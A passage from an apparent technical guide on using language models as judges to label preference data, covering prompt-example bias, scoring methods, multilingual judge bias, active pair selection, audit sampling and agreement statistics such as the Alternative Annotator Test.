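The mix of accept and reject verdicts in a prompt's examples can also influence a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this on a model's answers to questions about video clips. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, read each answer alongside the correct one and either accepted or rejected it. The researchers took 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and changed only the four examples in the prompt. Two annotators judged the same answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The table shows how many answers the judge accepted with each set of examples, and how many the annotators accepted.

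| | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, 1 accepted and 3 rejected examples | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Judge, 2 accepted and 2 rejected (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Judge, 3 accepted and 1 rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Annotators | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Only the skew towards acceptance changed the result much. On NExT-QA, it led the judge to accept 66 answers that the annotators had rejected, and to reject only 7 that they had accepted. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers. Accepted examples would then be enough to make it accept borderline answers, while rejected examples would first have to counteract that tendency. They did not record the token probabilities, which they could have used to test this explanation.

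The result comes from one judge and one set of examples with mostly accepted answers. That set also had a different mix of question types, which the researchers consider an unlikely cause but could not rule out. They did not test comparisons. If most of the examples in a comparison prompt end in "1", the judge may well favour the first position, but averaging over both orders should cancel much of that bias. A judge that accepts or rejects single answers has no second order to average over. Balancing the verdicts in the examples takes no extra effort in either case, and Lee and colleagues' two examples for harmlessness are balanced, with one ending in "2" and the other in "1".

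### Scores and explanations

A comparison gives only a relative label, so the judge picks a winner even if both answers misstate the law. Comparisons also take more calls than scoring. Comparing every pair of four answers in both orders takes twelve calls, while scoring each answer once takes four.

Lee and colleagues ask the judge for a mark from 1 to 10 and read the probability of every mark. The score is each mark times its probability, added up:

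score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose the judge gives one answer a 0.2 probability of a 6, 0.5 of a 7 and 0.3 of an 8, for an average score of 7.1. Another answer, with 0.4 on a 6, 0.5 on a 7 and 0.1 on an 8, averages 6.7. The most likely mark is 7 for both, so a team that kept only that mark would record a tie. On a nine-point scale, Wang and colleagues found such ties on 17% of RewardBench pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. In about 70% of those ties, the better answer had the higher average score. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument for average scores formally.

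Lee and colleagues then rescale the score to a range of −1 to 1, so 7.1 becomes about 0.36, and use it as the reward in the version of their method without a reward model. A reward model learns from the starting policy's answers and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. The judge avoids this problem because it needs no training on those answers, but this version requires many more calls to the judge.

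Scoring gives up the direct contrast between two answers, which strong judges use well. GPT-4o chose correctly on 90.5% of RewardBench pairs when it compared the answers and 88.0% when it scored them. Llama-3.1-8B did better when scoring (79.3%) than when comparing (74.2%). *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two methods can also contradict each other on the same answers. The paper's judge was trained partly to make its scores and comparisons agree, and adding that training stage raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 74.5% to 76.8% on one test.

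When a judge scores a single answer, there is no second answer to swap it with, but order can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores as a source of position bias. It proposes rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, which requires several calls to the judge per answer.

A written explanation contains the most information but is the hardest to use. It can help the policy find what to fix in a revision, or help an annotator find the sentence that matters. Generating one takes from a few dozen tokens to well over a thousand. But a correct verdict can come with a false reason. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge chose the better of two summaries, but one reason it gave was that the other summary said the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, which that summary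 didn't say. The error is harmless if only the preference label is used, but a model using the explanation to revise the summary would try to correct a claim that wasn't there. An annotator who reads the explanation first might also accept it without checking.

### Reading the judge's internal activations

A judge that gives the wrong verdict may still contain the information needed for the right one. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for this information in 50 open-weight judges, using the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better is worse. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Averaging lowered the figure from 48.3% because position bias had been hiding part of a preference for long answers, but it helped on seven other benchmarks.

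The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the judge's internal activations, on human labels from the same benchmark. The probe was right 84.6% of the time, but always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. Surface features therefore explain a good part of the probe's accuracy, but not all of it.

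Better labels also produced better policies. Mukherjee and Sitaram used DPO to train a small model on LLMBar pairs and tested it on 80 other pairs. The model ranked 46.3% of them correctly after training on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% after training on the probe's labels and 82.5% after training on human labels. On RewardBench 2, where the verdicts were already good, the probe raised accuracy only from 90.6% to 93.1% for the same judge and policy. The probe gave no advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric.

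The method requires a model whose activations the team can read and some human labels. The researchers used 256 labels in one comparison. The tenancy-law team could take these from its audit sample, but would need other audited pairs to test the probe. To judge whether the probe is worth the effort, the team can first check how often answer length alone predicts the human label. Across the eight benchmarks, the probe helped most where length was a good predictor, and the researchers suggest trying it when length alone is right at least 75% of the time.

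### What to record with each label

The team can correct a label later only if it knows how the judge produced it. For the pair with results of 0.70 and 0.40, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, temperature, reasoning on or off |
| Prompt | Version of the instructions or rubric, plus the examples and their verdicts |
| Order and probability | 0.70 for A when A is first, 0.40 for A when B is first |
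| Label | 0.55 for A |
| Ties | No tie option in the prompt, average of both orders kept as a soft label |

Tie rules differ between projects. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if the judge chooses the same answer in both orders, so this pair would have no winner. Other prompts let the judge declare a tie, but the order can still sway its verdict. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges had a tie option and still gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average when the answers were swapped. With Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues got the best results by offering no tie option, but their test pairs all had a clear winner, so a tie could only lower accuracy.

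Failed judge calls should be recorded separately. Ahmad and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as rejections and checked that this didn't change how their conditions ranked. In a preference dataset, it is safer to leave the label blank and run the pair again. If the team keeps both probabilities for every pair, it can change its tie rule later without running the judge again.

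## Using a judge to filter answers, cover rare cases and label difficult pairs

The tenancy-law team now has a judge that can score and compare answers, and must decide how to use it. Judges are most reliable when one answer is much worse than the other, so removing bad answers is the safest use. A judge can also label questions that few annotators can read, and pairs that are hard to decide. These uses save more, but wrong labels are more likely.

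### Filtering out bad answers

Some sampled answers aren't worth a lawyer's time, such as one that breaks off mid-sentence or one that explains mortgages to a tenant. A judge model can score each answer separately for less than a cent, and the team can set aside those below a cut-off.

It shouldn't delete those answers, because a preference pair needs a worse answer as well as a better one. Pairs with a large gap in quality can train a policy well even if neither answer is very good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, call this delta learning. They first tested it on the number of bold headings in an answer. The small open model Llama-3.2-3B averaged 5.9 headings per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. But after DPO taught it to prefer three headings to two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into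 a heading. Reversing the pairs cut the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

DPO had learned a direction from the difference between the answers and pushed the policy far beyond both of them. This can make a policy better than its training examples, but it can also exaggerate any trait that the chosen answers consistently have slightly more of, such as length or formality.

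The effect on general ability is smaller but still useful. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the larger Qwen model scored only 57.5. The original Tülu 3 recipe reached 63.0 using answers from much stronger models and scoring by GPT-4o that cost about $10,000. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave 62.9. For these pairs, using the judge gave no improvement over labelling by model size. The Allen Institute used the same principle to build the half of its Olmo 3 pairs that didn't involve a judge.

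A simplified case shows why two weak models can teach a stronger one. Suppose each model is a linear classifier that labels an input x as 0 or 1. The better teacher gives the label y_c and the worse teacher y_r. Preference training then moves the student's parameters by an amount proportional to

(y_c − y_r) x

If both teachers give the same label, the difference is zero and the student isn't updated, so the mistakes they share cancel out. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and it is more often the better teacher, so on average the updates move the student towards the correct classifier. Geng and colleagues prove that this improves the student with high probability when the model has many parameters and training doesn't go on too long.

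The two answers in a pair have to differ enough in quality. With Qwen models of seven sizes, the benefit grew with the gap up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs of answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and the 32- or 14-billion one left the policy worse than before. This may be because both answers were much better than anything the policy wrote, and DPO lowered the probability of both. A team that samples both answers from the same policy will often get a small gap, and could take the worse answer from a smaller model instead.

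### Choosing which answers to compare

Model size is a crude guide, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, predict the gap separately for each prompt. Their procedure works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families each answer the prompt.
2. A group of small networks, built on an existing reward model, scores every answer. The average of their scores is the estimate r, and their standard deviation σ measures the uncertainty. Each answer gets a range from r − βσ to r + βσ, where β sets how wide the range is.
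3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty answers.
4. A judge, Qwen3-235B, scores the two answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The higher average wins.
5. The networks train on the new labels before the next batch.

Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for selecting pairs of answers with a large gap in score. Suppose the score range is 7 to 8 for answer P, 4 to 9 for Q and 2 to 5 for R. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, which is Q over R because Q could score as high as 9 and R as low as 2. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random score from each range and takes the highest-scoring answer as the better one, then draws again and takes the lowest as the worse one. It usually picks P or Q as better and R as worse, but it sometimes tries a less likely pair, which helps the networks correct their estimates.

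The table compares these rules with four others. It shows gains in percentage points for a policy trained with DPO and tested on four benchmarks (starting from 50.6) and for a reward model tested on RewardBench 2 (starting from 29.0).

| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
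| Large Qwen model over small one | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Best and worst, after judging all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Trying to pick the two best answers did worse than picking at random. The answers it picked were good, with average scores of 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5, but they were too alike to be much use for training. The answers that DRTS picked averaged 4.75 and 1.97. Always pairing answers from the same two Qwen models worked well for DPO but poorly for the reward model, probably because the pairs lacked variety.

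With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random ones, so the team would need at most one-sixth as many labels. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. Much of the policy's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a language model as judge. Without that benchmark, the gain is still clearly larger for DRTS (8.3 points) than for random pairs (3.6 points).

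The method saves labels but not computation. Generating thirty answers to every prompt takes far more computation than having a judge compare two of them, so the method makes most sense when people supply the labels. Melikidze and colleagues used only a judge's labels, and it is untested whether equally few labels from lawyers would work as well. The team could reduce the computation by using fewer models, since a pool of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as all thirty. A pool of only the 15 largest did much worse. The method also starts from a reward model that already works well on general questions but may give poor estimates for tenancy law.

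All these methods depend on the judge's ability to recognise a bad answer. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs in which the better answer was plain and the worse one was more elaborate and heavily formatted. Kimi-K3, a large open model, chose correctly 83.6% of the time, but Mistral-Small-24B did so only 29.7% of the time, well below chance. A filter built on the smaller model could discard many good, plain answers, and nobody would notice because nobody reads the discarded answers. The team should therefore have a lawyer read a random sample of them. If a sample of 200 contains no good answers, good answers probably make up less than 1.5% of all those discarded.

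### Labelling rare languages and specialist questions

Judges are also attractive where annotators are scarce. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) employed 15 annotators with native or near-native skills to label pairs in seven languages, including Yoruba, Urdu and Norwegian. Each pair took 12 minutes on average because the annotators judged five qualities and explained each choice, and at $25 an hour that came to $5 per pair. A judge costs about the same per token in any language and is available even in languages for which a team can't find a single annotator, but those are also the languages with the least text in its training data.

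Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, measured how much accuracy suffers. They asked seven judges to choose between the correct answer and a wrong one on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less so in Asian languages, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B did little better than guessing. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain these differences, since the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which are more common online. Similarity to English may also matter.

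Judges can also favour an answer because of its language. Zhou and colleagues gave judges pairs with one answer in English and one in another language, then compared their accuracy when the English answer was correct with their accuracy when the other answer was. A judge with no preference would do equally well in both cases. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was in English, despite instructions to ignore language. When the question was in the other language, judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B still favoured English almost every time, while M-Prometheus-14B, trained as a multilingual judge, nearly always favoured the language of the question.

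One possible cause is perplexity, since a judge may simply prefer text that it finds familiar. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing the judge's preference for each answer with the difference in perplexity between the two. For M-Prometheus-14B, judging English against Chinese answers, the correlation was only −0.3 to −0.4, which means that perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. They then fitted a regression with and without the language of the answers:

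preference = a + b × (perplexity difference) + (effect of the language)

Adding the language term improved the fit, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. The judge can therefore treat two equally familiar answers differently because of their language. The size of this effect is uncertain because, to measure perplexity fairly, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's style, and any errors in the rewriting would make perplexity look less important than it is.

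If a policy answers some questions from Yoruba speakers in Yoruba and others in English, labels from a judge that favours English would train it to switch to English, even if its Yoruba answers were better. The team can prevent this by comparing only answers in the same language, but the judge may still do little better than guess between two Yoruba answers.

In PRIMEAPE's human preference data, twelve judges chose between answer A, answer B and a tie. They agreed with the annotators most often in Hindi, not English, so accuracy doesn't simply follow the size of a language. Ties may account for part of this. Judges rarely call a tie, and the Hindi annotators did so for only 2.0% of pairs when rating overall quality, compared with 33.5% in Urdu. On safety in Yoruba, where the annotators usually saw no difference, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models agreed with them 6% of the time because they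 almost always picked a winner. Each language other than English has only 86 to 200 pairs, with one annotator per pair, so the data is more useful for finding failures like this one than for ranking languages.

Using several judges doesn't make up for the missing annotators. In 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges all gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. A majority vote of the five was right 68.2% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone (68.8%). Always giving the most common label would have been right 66.0% of the time.

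Specialist topics raise similar doubts. In the exam questions, the gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in fields such as psychology, business and economics, where the content depends more on local conditions. Tenancy law is even more local, so a judge that knows one country's rules could confidently apply them to a tenant in another. On Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences on expert-level questions, the 21 judges in *JudgeProfile* agreed with people only 59.6% of the time on average, and the best reached 66.4%. It isn't clear from these figures how many disagreements were mistakes about the subject and how many were differences of taste, and the two need different remedies.

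### Hard to check, or a matter of taste

Suppose a tenant asks when the landlord must return a deposit, and the two answers give different dates. The pair is hard to label without working through the rules, but the tenant's question has a correct answer. Now suppose both answers give the correct date, but one is brief and the other is longer and more sympathetic. Checking won't show which is better, because tenants will disagree.

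Cao and colleagues call a judgment subjective when it has no single correct answer. In one of their examples, someone asks whether to buy a stand mixer with a tilting head or a lifting bowl. All seven people who compared two replies agreed that one was more concise and the other more vivid, but they split three to three on which was better, with one abstention. The 21 judges split 10 to 11. Across the study, judges who picked different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality, such as detail or caution, so they mostly saw the same differences but weighted them differently.

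Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy (64.2%) and on whether the final answer was correct (66.0%). This suggests that the team can sort difficult pairs by asking two judges separately which answer is more accurate, more detailed, warmer and so on. If the judges disagree about accuracy, someone needs to check the facts. If they agree on every quality but choose different winners, the choice is probably a matter of taste.

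Newer judges have become much better at checking. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. According to *RTLC* (2026), which tests a prompting method on it, the labels come from external verification and not from crowdworkers. MT-Bench records which answers people preferred. Norman and colleagues ran the same judges on both in March and April 2026:

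| Judge | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 96.4% | 84.9% |

Judges eliminated most of their errors on JudgeBench in two years, but their agreement with human preferences barely changed. A stronger judge can identify the right answer by solving the problem, but it can't work out which of two good answers a particular person would like. The people who labeled the data also don't always agree with each other.

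Even where answers can be checked, a judge that does well on one benchmark may do less well on other tasks. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues found that Kimi-K3 was right on 93.5% of their test pairs from JudgeBench but only 73.8% of those from IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows instructions better. No other judge of the 21 tested scored higher on the IF-RewardBench pairs. A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee useful labels. Melikidze and colleagues tried a reward model that scored higher than their judge on RewardBench 2, but its labels produced markedly worse policies.

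### Checking the answer in stages

A weaker judge can label checkable pairs well if it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. To stop GPT-3.5 from rewarding style over correctness, Li and colleagues divided its work on mathematics and multiple-choice questions into three stages:

1. The judge finds the final answer in each response and compares it with a known solution.
2. The responses go into a correct group and a wrong group. Every correct response beats every wrong one. Two wrong responses count as a tie, and the reward model learns nothing from them.
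3. The judge compares the correct responses with one another, looking at each step of the reasoning.

If four of the nine responses to a prompt are correct, sorting them by correctness decides 20 of the 36 pairs. The judge compares the reasoning in the 6 pairs where both responses are correct, and the 10 pairs where both are incorrect drop out. Most of the labels therefore depend on reading a final answer correctly, which is far easier than judging a proof.

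Human evaluators checked 500 pairs in each main category. Label accuracy rose from 55.55% to 80.0% on mathematics, and from 48.13%, which is no better than guessing, to 82.21% on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on open questions stayed at 78.05% because the researchers had no reference answers for them and kept the ordinary comparison. The remaining errors in mathematics probably come from misread final answers and from comparisons between two correct solutions.

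Training on the staged labels also raised the policy's share of satisfactory answers by 2.08 percentage points, or 5 of the 240 test prompts, whereas training on ordinary AI labels had lowered it. The staged version used 1,000 additional harmful prompts in training, so better checking may not explain the whole difference.

Today's best judges could solve most of those mathematics problems without help, so reference answers matter less there than they did in 2024. They still matter when the answer depends on something the judge may not know, such as a local deposit rule that changed last year. For each common type of question, a lawyer could write down the correct deadline, the notice period and the law they come from. The judge would then extract the deadline from each answer and compare it with the lawyer's. One set of notes can serve hundreds of questions, so the lawyer's time covers far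 more questions than it would if spent labelling pairs.

These pairs are also worth the effort as training data. A right and a wrong answer may look almost equally good, but they differ greatly in quality, and training on a correct label moves the policy in a useful direction. Answers that differ only in taste are much closer in quality.

### Labelling matters of taste

Reference answers can't help a judge choose between two correct answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were about 96% accurate overall on a classification task but only 62% to 66% on its ambiguous items. In such cases, the judge lacks information about the people the policy will serve.

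Cao and colleagues found that a fairly small number of labels can supply some of it. They had each judge compare two answers on 87 separate qualities, then used existing preference labels to estimate how much each quality should count:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here σ is the logistic function, b is a constant, each d records which answer has more of a quality, and each w is the weight of that quality. The judge doesn't change. On preferences from Reddit, the source of the question about mixers, average accuracy on new pairs rose from 58.1% to 66.9%. With 256 labels per dataset, this reweighting also beat fine-tuning on all four judges compared.

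On JudgeBench, however, the same method lowered average accuracy from 73.2% to 70.9%, and Kimi-K3's fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. A weighted list of qualities can imitate someone's taste, but it is a poor way to decide which answer is correct. Before correcting the judge, the team should therefore separate pairs where both answers are sound from pairs where one is wrong, and fit weights only to the first group. If it has no labels from tenants yet, it can leave that group out or record a soft label near 0.5, and save the closest pairs for people to label.

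The table sets out the main evidence for each use and the check that it needs.

| Use | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering answers and choosing pairs with a large gap | 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs beat 60,000 random ones (Melikidze and colleagues) | People read a sample of the discarded answers |
| Labelling rare languages | Some judges do little better than guessing in Yoruba and Swahili (Zhou and colleagues) | A separate audit sample for each language, with both answers in the same language |
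| Labelling specialist questions | Average agreement with people of 59.6% on expert-level questions (Cao and colleagues) | Experts audit each topic, and the judge receives the relevant rules |
| Labelling pairs with a right answer | Label accuracy in mathematics rose from 55.55% to 80.0% with staged checking (Li and colleagues) | Reference answers, plus a test of whether the judge reads final answers correctly |
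| Labelling matters of taste | The best judge beat GPT-4o by only 1.7 points on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Labels from several of the people the policy will serve |

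## Checking the judge against people

The tenancy-law team can find out how far to trust its judge by comparing the judge's labels with people's on an audit sample. It is hard to decide how much agreement is enough, because people also disagree with each other and some label carelessly.

### Drawing the sample

The team should draw the pairs at random from everything the judge has labelled. If it picks pairs that look interesting, the result describes only those pairs. At least three people then label each pair independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or explanation, and each person sees the two answers in a random order. They need the same options as the judge, because if people can declare a tie and the judge can't, every tie counts as an error by the judge.

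The size of the sample determines its precision. If the judge agrees with people on 75% of n audited pairs, the 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n)

This comes to 15 percentage points for 30 pairs, 8.5 for 100 and 2.7 for 1,000.

The team needs one set of pairs for improving the judge's instructions and another for measuring the result. If it tries ten versions of the instructions on the same 100 pairs and keeps the best, that version's score on those pairs will be too high, because part of its lead is luck.

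Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* describes thirty labels from a specialist as far more useful than 300 from non-experts. This is a rule of thumb with no experiment behind it. Thirty labels from a lawyer could reveal that the judge keeps overlooking notice periods, but they are too few to show whether it agrees with lawyers 65% or 85% of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

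Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and a person give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the judge and a lawyer each choose answer A half the time, they will agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. Raw agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

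With answers in random order and no ties, the agreement expected by chance is always close to 50%, so kappa adds little to the raw agreement figure. Kappa matters more when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose the judge accepts or rejects single answers, and both it and the lawyer accept 90% of them. They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

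Even a perfect judge can't agree with everyone when people disagree. Lee and colleagues' best judge, for example, agreed with people on summaries about as often as people agreed with each other. But such a comparison is fair only if both figures measure the same thing. Suppose the judge and three annotators are equally good, and each independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. Their agreement still depends on the comparison:

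| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judge with one annotator | 68% |
| One annotator with another | 68% |
| Judge with the majority of three annotators | 74% |
| One annotator with the majority, own vote included | 84% |

A team would think the judge better than a person if it compared the judge's 74% with the annotators' 68%, but worse if it used the 84% for the comparison instead.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

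Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this problem by leaving out one annotator at a time and comparing both the judge and that annotator with the people who remain. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the annotator left out.
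2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's. This is the judge's advantage probability. Count the reverse for the annotator. Equal shares count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the annotator's probability, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's probability is significantly higher than the reduced figure.
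5. Repeat for every annotator, and correct the results for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three lawyers label 100 pairs. The judge agrees with the second and third lawyers better than the first lawyer does on 15 pairs, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The judge therefore does at least as well as the first lawyer on 80 pairs, and the lawyer does at least as well as the judge on 85, which gives advantage probabilities of 0.80 and 0.85. An allowance of 0.2 lowers the lawyer's figure to 0.65, and the judge's is then significantly higher (t = −2.5, p = 0.006). An allowance of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.75, and the judge's lead could be due to chance. Because the allowance can change the outcome, the team should fix it before seeing the results. At the earlier estimate of about $17 a label, the 300 labels for this test would cost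 roughly $5,000.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With plain prompts, none passed the test on MT-Bench, where experts compared two conversations and could call a tie. The experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49, and GPT-4o matched their majority 68% of the time. Without the test, GPT-4o's 68% might have looked good enough. However, failing doesn't prove that a judge is worse than a person. Each pair had an average of just over two expert labels, so when one expert was left out, the judge and that expert usually had only one other label to match. Disagreement among annotators also makes the test harder to pass.

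The test also requires each annotator to label a good part of the sample, whereas in preference work many people may each label only a few pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for this case. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after, repeating this many times on resampled items. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. The judge passes if it is unlikely to increase disagreement by more than a tenth. If people reach an alpha of 0.4, their disagreement is 0.6, which may rise to 0.66, so the mixed group's alpha may fall to 0.34.

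When the prompt asked for reasoning first, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each judge, the number rose to 95, although trying several prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Often, about 100 items were enough. Results depended heavily on the dataset, with every judge passing on sentiment in restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness.

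Most of the datasets in which people compared generated outputs had human agreement below 0.2. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random could pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. MultiPref, a text preference dataset, reached 0.28, and replacing one of its human labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised agreement to 0.33.

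Both tests favor a judge that agrees with the majority. In a simulation where a large and a small group of annotators had different tastes, a judge that followed the large group usually passed. To make its assistant suit both private and social tenants, the tenancy-law team would have to run the test separately on each group's labels.

### What an average hides

Suppose the judge agrees with lawyers on 80% of ordinary questions, which make up nine-tenths of the dataset, but on only 45% of questions about eviction, which make up the rest. The overall figure is

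0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 45% = 76.5%

The eviction labels are no better than coin flips, even though the overall result looks acceptable. A random audit of 100 pairs would include about ten on eviction, far too few to reveal the problem. An audit of 1,000 would include about 100, giving a margin of error of 10 percentage points for eviction.

Auditing the groups separately is cheaper. With 300 pairs from each, the margins of error are about 5 points for ordinary questions and 6 for eviction. The team then has to weight the results by each group's share of the dataset, because eviction makes up half the audit but only a tenth of the data. A simple average over all 600 pairs would give 62.5%.

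Calderon and colleagues found splits like this in the datasets they examined. Every model that could read images passed when rating features of skin lesions such as the number of colours, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When the models rated emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, and every model failed on four of the other nine qualities. A team checking its own judge can look for similar splits by topic, language, answer length and the quality being judged.

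Rare problems are even easier to miss. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of the judges' warnings were correct. This can happen even with an accurate judge. If one message in 10,000 is a real failure, and the judge catches it but also flags 166 harmless ones, it classifies 98.3% of messages correctly, but only one of its 167 warnings is correct. MagicSchool raised the share of correct warnings to 49% by requiring repeated runs to agree, choosing a model for each judge and softening the rubrics. The judges still caught every case in a test set of severe failures.

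### When people have no shared preference

Three labels per pair may not reveal that people are divided. If tenants are evenly split between two answers, three of them will still all agree a quarter of the time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 25 labels for every item in *Artificial Hivemind*, a study known mainly for showing how similar different models' answers are. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, people rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of answers. This gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. People often disagreed about which answer was better.

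The researchers then compared average human ratings with scores from four judges, six reward models and 56 language models. The language models' scores were based on each answer's perplexity. Scores from all three kinds of model followed human ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. The same was true for ratings of pairs of answers.

This drop exaggerates how much worse the models become, because part of it would occur even with a perfect judge. If ratings of the same answer typically differ by a point from person to person, the average of 25 ratings is still uncertain by 0.2 points. When the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the measured averages. When the standard deviation is only 0.2, the correlation would be about 0.71. The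 averages are also less certain for answers that people disagree about.

Jiang and colleagues point out that reward models give different scores to answers that people on average like equally. A policy trained on those scores learns to favor one answer even though people on average don't. An audit with only three labels per pair can't reliably identify these cases, so it makes sense to collect more, perhaps 15 or 25 per pair, on a small subset of pairs where the choice is a matter of taste.

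### Correcting a figure drawn from judge labels

An audit can also correct totals that come from the judge. Suppose the team wants to know how often people would prefer its new policy's answers to the old one's. The judge chooses the new answer in 68% of all 50,000 pairs. On 1,000 audited pairs, it does so 67% of the time, but people do so only 55% of the time. The correction takes the judge's rate on all pairs and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the audited ones:

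68% + (55% − 67%) = 56%

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the method measures the judge's bias instead of trying to build a better judge. The result is only one point away from people's own 55%. They differ because the judge chose the new answer slightly less often in the audit than in the full dataset, which suggests that the audited pairs happened to be a little unfavourable to the new policy.

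*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected figure, which can be written as

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

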